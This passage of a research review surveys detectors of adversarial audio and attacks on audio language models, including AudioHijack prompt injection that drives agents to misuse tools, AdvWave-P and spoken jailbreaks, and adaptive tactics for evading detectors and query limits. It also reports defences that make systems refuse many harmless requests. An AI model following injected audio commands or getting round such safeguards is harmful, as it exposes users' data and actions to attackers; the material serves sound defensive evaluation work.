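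Keeping the detector secret is another option. In the image tests, an attacker who trained a copy of the extra-class detector on different data still succeeded 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same attack needed without a detector. Secrecy may work better for speech recognisers, since Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that optimised attacks almost never transferred from one recogniser to another. But they also describe attacks that target the standard step that turns sound into features and need little knowledge of the model behind it. Perturbations made for speaker verifiers and countermeasures often do transfer. Kayhan and Yan therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

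Combining detectors gives the attacker more conditions to meet. In the two-number example, an attacker needs v above 1 to pass the detector that scores u − v. Adding a second detector that flags any v of 0.5 or more would make it impossible to pass both. If there were a third number, w, and the first score were u − v − w, the attacker could raise w instead. The second detector would also reject any genuine speech with a high v. One detector in the 2017 tests rejected any image that failed one or more of a series of checks, and it rejected 92% of ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that complex defences often depend on only one or two of their parts, so an attacker may be able to ignore the rest.

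A defender can also try to make attacks harder by forcing the attacker to add distortion, as WaveGuard's re-synthesis did. This helps if someone is listening and might notice it, or if the distortion spoils the attack itself, as it seems to have done when Panariello and colleagues combined their strongest countermeasure with a verifier.

Query limits slow attackers who learn from the system's answers. FakeBob needed almost 2,500 queries on average against one commercial service, which would take five days at a limit of 500 a day. An attacker with ten accounts would need only half a day, and the QFA2SR attack sends nothing to the target beforehand, so a query limit doesn't slow it. The operator can at least give the same refusal whether the detector or the verifier rejected the recording, so that the refusal doesn't tell the attacker which one did.

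### What a credible test reports

Adaptive tests have become standard in research on adversarial examples. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences had been tested this way in 2017, about a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. Most of the thirteen defences they defeated had already passed an adaptive test, so a paper needs to show that its adaptive attack was strong.

A paper that evaluates a detector should first state what the attacker knows about the recogniser, the detector and any random numbers the system uses, because "black-box" alone is too vague. The attack should then target every part of the system at once, including any cleaning step, second detector or verifier. The Malafide filters did not do this, nor did the test of DistriBlock with its extra noise-removal check.

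It is harder to show that the search for a perturbation has worked. An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, but Yang and colleagues' attack on their own temporal dependency check did not. Running the search for longer should not raise the success rate much. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend trying more than one search method and checking that improving the quantity the search optimises makes the attack more likely to succeed. They found published attacks that could have optimised this quantity perfectly and still failed. Their own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but they had to adjust each one to its defence, and they concluded, judging by the tools of 2020, that nobody could automate this work.

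The attack's success rate at one limit on perturbation size is a poor measure of how much protection a detector gives, so the paper should also report how large the perturbation was when the attack succeeded, with and without the detector. If the detector is for physical attacks, the researchers need to play the adaptive recordings through real loudspeakers, because playback may destroy the adjustments that let a perturbation evade the detector when the audio is supplied as a file.

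All of these figures depend on the detector's threshold. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false rejection rate of 1%. They also ask researchers to release their code, having had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because no code was available. Releasing the code for the adaptive attack matters just as much, since without it nobody can find out why an attack failed.

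Invented results for a detector with a false rejection rate of 1% might look like this:

| Attacker | Success as a file | Success after playback | Median loudness of successful perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces no detector | 100% | 55% | −38 dB |
| Ignores the detector | 3% | 1% | −38 dB |
| Knows the design but has no copy | 40% | 12% | −33 dB |
| Knows everything except the random numbers | 95% | 35% | −27 dB |

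The detector stops 97% of attacks on files in the second row's test, but only 5% when the attacker has studied it, though it also makes the perturbation 11 decibels louder. It is still some use against attacks played through loudspeakers, where it cuts the success rate from 55% to 35%.

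## Do these detectors protect voice systems built on language models?

Existing detectors give these systems little protection. In 2026, researchers tested WaveGuard's distortions against an attack on audio language models and found that they detected it barely better than guessing. A detector that reads the model's internal attention caught 93% of the same attacks, but only 69% once the attacker took it into account. A harmful request spoken aloud is a separate problem, because the recording contains no perturbation to detect.

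### What changes when a language model does the listening

In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser wrote a transcript and a separate text model answered it. An operator can still run WaveGuard or the temporal dependency check on such a system, because both compare transcripts. Newer systems use audio language models, which take in sound and text together. They turn the sound into audio tokens or numerical features that go straight into the language model, so there may be no transcript to compare.

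Comparing replies is harder than comparing transcripts. If a user uploads a recording and asks which language it is in, "Spanish" and "The speaker is speaking in Spanish" are both correct, but most of their characters differ. Generation is also partly random, so two runs on the same recording can produce different replies.

The harm also changes, because some of these models can call tools that search the web, download files or send email. An agent could send someone's calendar to a stranger before the user reads the reply, so a detector has to finish before the tool runs.

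### The AudioHijack experiments

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. In its attack, AudioHijack, the attacker can alter only a recording, such as a meeting or a music clip, and never sees the instruction that the user gives the assistant with it. These recordings often arrive as files rather than through a loudspeaker, so a replay detector has no playback to detect.

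Average success rates on 13 models were 79 to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Recordings prepared on open models also made three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral misuse tools in 41 to 65% of trials. The researchers then tried five defences:

| Defence | What it relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Examples of injected commands | Success fell by less than 7 points for most misbehaviours |
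| Self-review | The model's opinion of its own reply | 28% of attacks caught, 4% false rejection rate |
| WaveGuard's distortions | Change in word probabilities after distorting the sound | AUC below 0.6 |
| Masking audio tokens | Change in word probabilities after hiding part of the audio | AUC 0.71–0.85, EER 21–36% |
| Attention classifier | Attention to the recording compared with the instruction | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 |
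| Attention classifier, adaptive attack | The same | Precision 0.90, recall 0.69 |

In self-review, the model receives the user's instruction and its own reply, and decides whether the reply follows an injected command. This check caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse a request or say it could not hear the audio, because such replies look like ordinary failures. It did better on openly malicious behaviour, so the 28% average may understate its value to an operator who worries mainly about dangerous actions.

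### Comparing probabilities instead of transcripts

The masking and distortion tests use the same score. Before choosing each word, the model gives every candidate a probability. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of candidate i before and after the change to the audio, the score is the symmetric divergence:

D = Σ over i of [ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × log(pᵢ / qᵢ) ]

An invented example shows why this is a noisier signal than a transcript. Suppose that a genuine request has three suitable opening words:

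| Recording | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.14 |

The genuine recording has the higher score, although any of its openings would lead to a good answer. The adversarial recording's score hardly changes because the attack has made the model assign very high probability to one reply. Chen and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence and use it to explain why hiding more of the audio made detection worse.

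They suggest that the distortions failed because AudioHijack's perturbation resembles the natural echo of a room, which filtering or coarser rounding doesn't remove, and because the probabilities are an unstable signal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it differs from WaveGuard's own tests in the attack, the model and the score. But masking reached an AUC of up to 0.85 with the same score, so the score must carry some information. This suggests the distortions are the bigger problem.

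The test also left out mel re-synthesis, which had held up best when attackers took WaveGuard into account. The four distortions it included were quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding.

Distorting the audio stops some attacks on language models. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, used a noise played from a laptop to make Qwen2-Audio respond as if it had heard "Hey Qwen". After a phone had recorded the noise, every change of sampling rate they tried stopped the attack, as did the neural codec EnCodec at every setting. The original file was more robust and still worked in all ten trials after a 20% change of sampling rate. These results cover one short phrase, and the researchers expect that an attacker who knew about the distortions could prepare for them.

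### Reading the model's attention

As a language model produces each word, it gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. The attention detector reads these weights and calculates

D = W(recording) − W(instruction)

for every attention head in every layer. In an invented case, one head might give 0.4 of its attention to the recording and 0.5 to the user's instruction, a difference of −0.1. Under attack, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.1, a difference of 0.7. The detector compresses all these differences into a few numbers, and a linear classifier separates genuine from adversarial recordings.

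This signal is more closely tied to the attack's purpose than most traces other detectors use. AudioHijack has to make the model follow the recording whatever the user asked, which shifts the model's attention away from the user's instruction. An attacker can reduce this shift, but the attack then works less well, which Chen and colleagues call a trade-off between effectiveness and detectability.

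However, in their adaptive test, the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the detector's miss rate rose from 7% to 31%. If an attack normally succeeds 90% of the time, and the detector misses successful and failed attempts equally often, about 6% of attempts would succeed undetected (0.90 × 0.07). Adapting the attack would raise that share about fourfold, to 25% (0.80 × 0.31), even if its success rate fell by the full 10 points.

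The drop in precision to 0.90 is odd. If the classifier and the mix of test recordings had stayed the same, so would the number of false alarms, and precision would have dropped only to about 0.97. This suggests that the researchers retrained the classifier on the new attack or changed the test recordings. If they retrained it, an operator whose classifier was trained only on the original attack might catch fewer than 69%.

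The adaptive attacker also only weakened the effect on attention. An attacker who searched directly for recordings that fool the classifier would probably do better. Using the detector requires access to the model's internals and a way to tell the recording from the instruction. Telling them apart is easy when the user types a question about a file, but harder when one microphone picks up both.

### What the frequency audit means for detection

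A classifier that uses only the sound may do as well as one that uses the model's internals. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind AudioHijack, audited an attack called AdvWave-P, which adds a faint perturbation to a spoken harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 0.8% of 520 requests without the perturbation and 76.7% with it.

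Using 50 of the requests, the researchers compared four detectors. They tested each one against clean speech, and then against speech that they had degraded with random noise or with MP3 or Opus compression:

| Detector | AUC against clean speech | AUC against degraded speech |
|---|---|---|
| Share of energy at high frequencies | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Spectral flatness (how noise-like the sound is) | 1.00 | 0.57 |
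| Classifier trained on mel features | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Classifier trained on the model's layer 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Spectral flatness appears to be a perfect detector only when the comparison excludes ordinary noise. Both trained classifiers passed the harder test that included noise, so reading the model's internals brought no measurable benefit. The AudioHijack experiments did not include a classifier trained directly on the sound, so it is unclear whether attention adds anything there. A fair test of such a classifier would need genuine speech from echoing rooms, because the perturbation resembles such speech.

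The classifiers were trained and tested on only one attack, so their scores don't measure how well they detect unfamiliar ones. The layer-30 classifier also detected perturbations at half and twice the training strength, with an AUC of 1.00, although these drew harmful answers only 32% and 40% of the time. It had learned to recognise this family of perturbations whether or not they produced harmful answers.

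The audit also gives little support to detectors that monitor a single frequency band. Removing the perturbation from any one of eight bands cut the attack's success rate from 77% to between 5% and 29%. The band from 5.6 to 8 kilohertz seemed to matter most, but it also contained the most perturbation energy, and the ranking changed when the researchers divided the spectrum differently. In a pilot with 20 requests, perturbations confined to a random half of the frequencies succeeded 86% of the time on average, so an attacker could probably shift much of the perturbation out of a monitored band.

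These results also do not show that a filter would stop the attack. The researchers removed frequencies from the perturbation alone, but an operator receives the perturbation mixed with speech, so filtering would remove part of the speech too.

### Commands from another voice

Some attackers play a disguised command while the user is talking. PhantomSound works in a similar way, and replay detectors missed nearly all of its attacks. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CADV, a detector for this case that separates the recording into its sources and checks whether the same person is speaking throughout. It needs no voice sample in advance.

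CADV reduced the success rate of commands carried by ultrasound from 82% to 34%, and of commands in a foreign language from 72% to 29%. It rejected at most 1.5% of genuine requests in a station, a park, a bus or street traffic, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting, because other people's conversation also looks like an injected command. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases. An attacker who clones the user's voice could defeat the consistency check, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

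### Harmful requests spoken plainly

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its safety rules, and the attacker is usually the user. Some jailbreaks use a hidden perturbation, as AdvWave-P does, but ordinary words are often enough. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides these attacks by whether they change the words, the way of speaking, the waveform or the model's internal representations. Detectors of adversarial audio target only optimised changes to the waveform.

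Feng and colleagues tested two defences on ten open models, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. VoiceShield is a classifier that screens the audio before the model receives it, and the other defence is a cautionary instruction in the prompt. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer, with the cost to harmless requests in the last row:

| Request | No defence | VoiceShield | Cautionary prompt |
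|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, spoken plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| With a spoken jailbreak prompt | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Framed as a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 sound effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

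VoiceShield stopped almost all explicit jailbreak prompts but did little to stop an attacker who could try 20 voices. The cautionary prompt worked much better against that attacker, but it also made the system refuse almost half of all harmless requests. None of the attacks used an optimised perturbation, so the table doesn't show how either defence would handle AudioHijack.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which introduced the guard, reports that it missed only 2.3% of malicious recordings in its own test. The newer experiment implies a far higher miss rate. According to the timing data, the guard blocked about 40 of the 200 requests when nobody disguised them. The rise in refusals means that roughly 14 or more of those were harmless, so the guard blocked at most about 26 of the 100 harmful requests. It may have learned to recognise the wording of jailbreak prompts better than harmful intent.

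A detector can also look for signs of harmful intent inside the model. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's middle layers often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model answers both. Its defence uses this signal to trigger a refusal. The defence reduced unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% on average, or to 2.6% when training had not included that type of test. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points. The paper did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

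Liao and colleagues also tried transcribing the audio with Whisper first, which would again give an operator a transcript. On Qwen2-Audio, this cut unsafe answers from 42% to 3% for harmful requests spread across a conversation, but raised them from 17% to 31% for disguised and multilingual requests.

Checks for harmful content can't replace a detector of hidden perturbations, because an attacker can hide a command that would be acceptable if it came from the user, such as "Send my calendar to this address." *AudioJailbreak* (2025) shows this problem in a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio. The attack never got the model to answer a harmful request, but audio added after a user's harmless question made it give a rude refusal chosen by the attacker. This worked at least once in ten tries for 13 to 34% of questions, depending on which model the attacker had used to prepare the audio.

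*AudioGuard* (2026) checks a transcript and also runs a detector for sounds such as gunfire or a child's voice. A transcript check can miss a perturbation that affects the language model but not the guard's speech recogniser, because the transcript will contain only the innocent words.

### Counting the cost

Feng and colleagues also measured how long attacks and defences take. Framing a request as a story took about 12 seconds in total, compared with 75 seconds for trying 20 voices, and they consider the story the more practical threat. But a 75-second wait is unlikely to deter an attacker. The number of requests is more useful to the operator, because trying 20 voices may send the model 20 versions of one request, which a query limit or a check for repeated requests could catch.

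VoiceShield itself took 0.14 seconds. For requests that every model refused, it reduced the average time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the language model. The cautionary prompt also saved time, partly by producing shorter refusals. A defence can therefore look efficient by refusing many requests, so its speed means little without the share of harmless requests it refuses.
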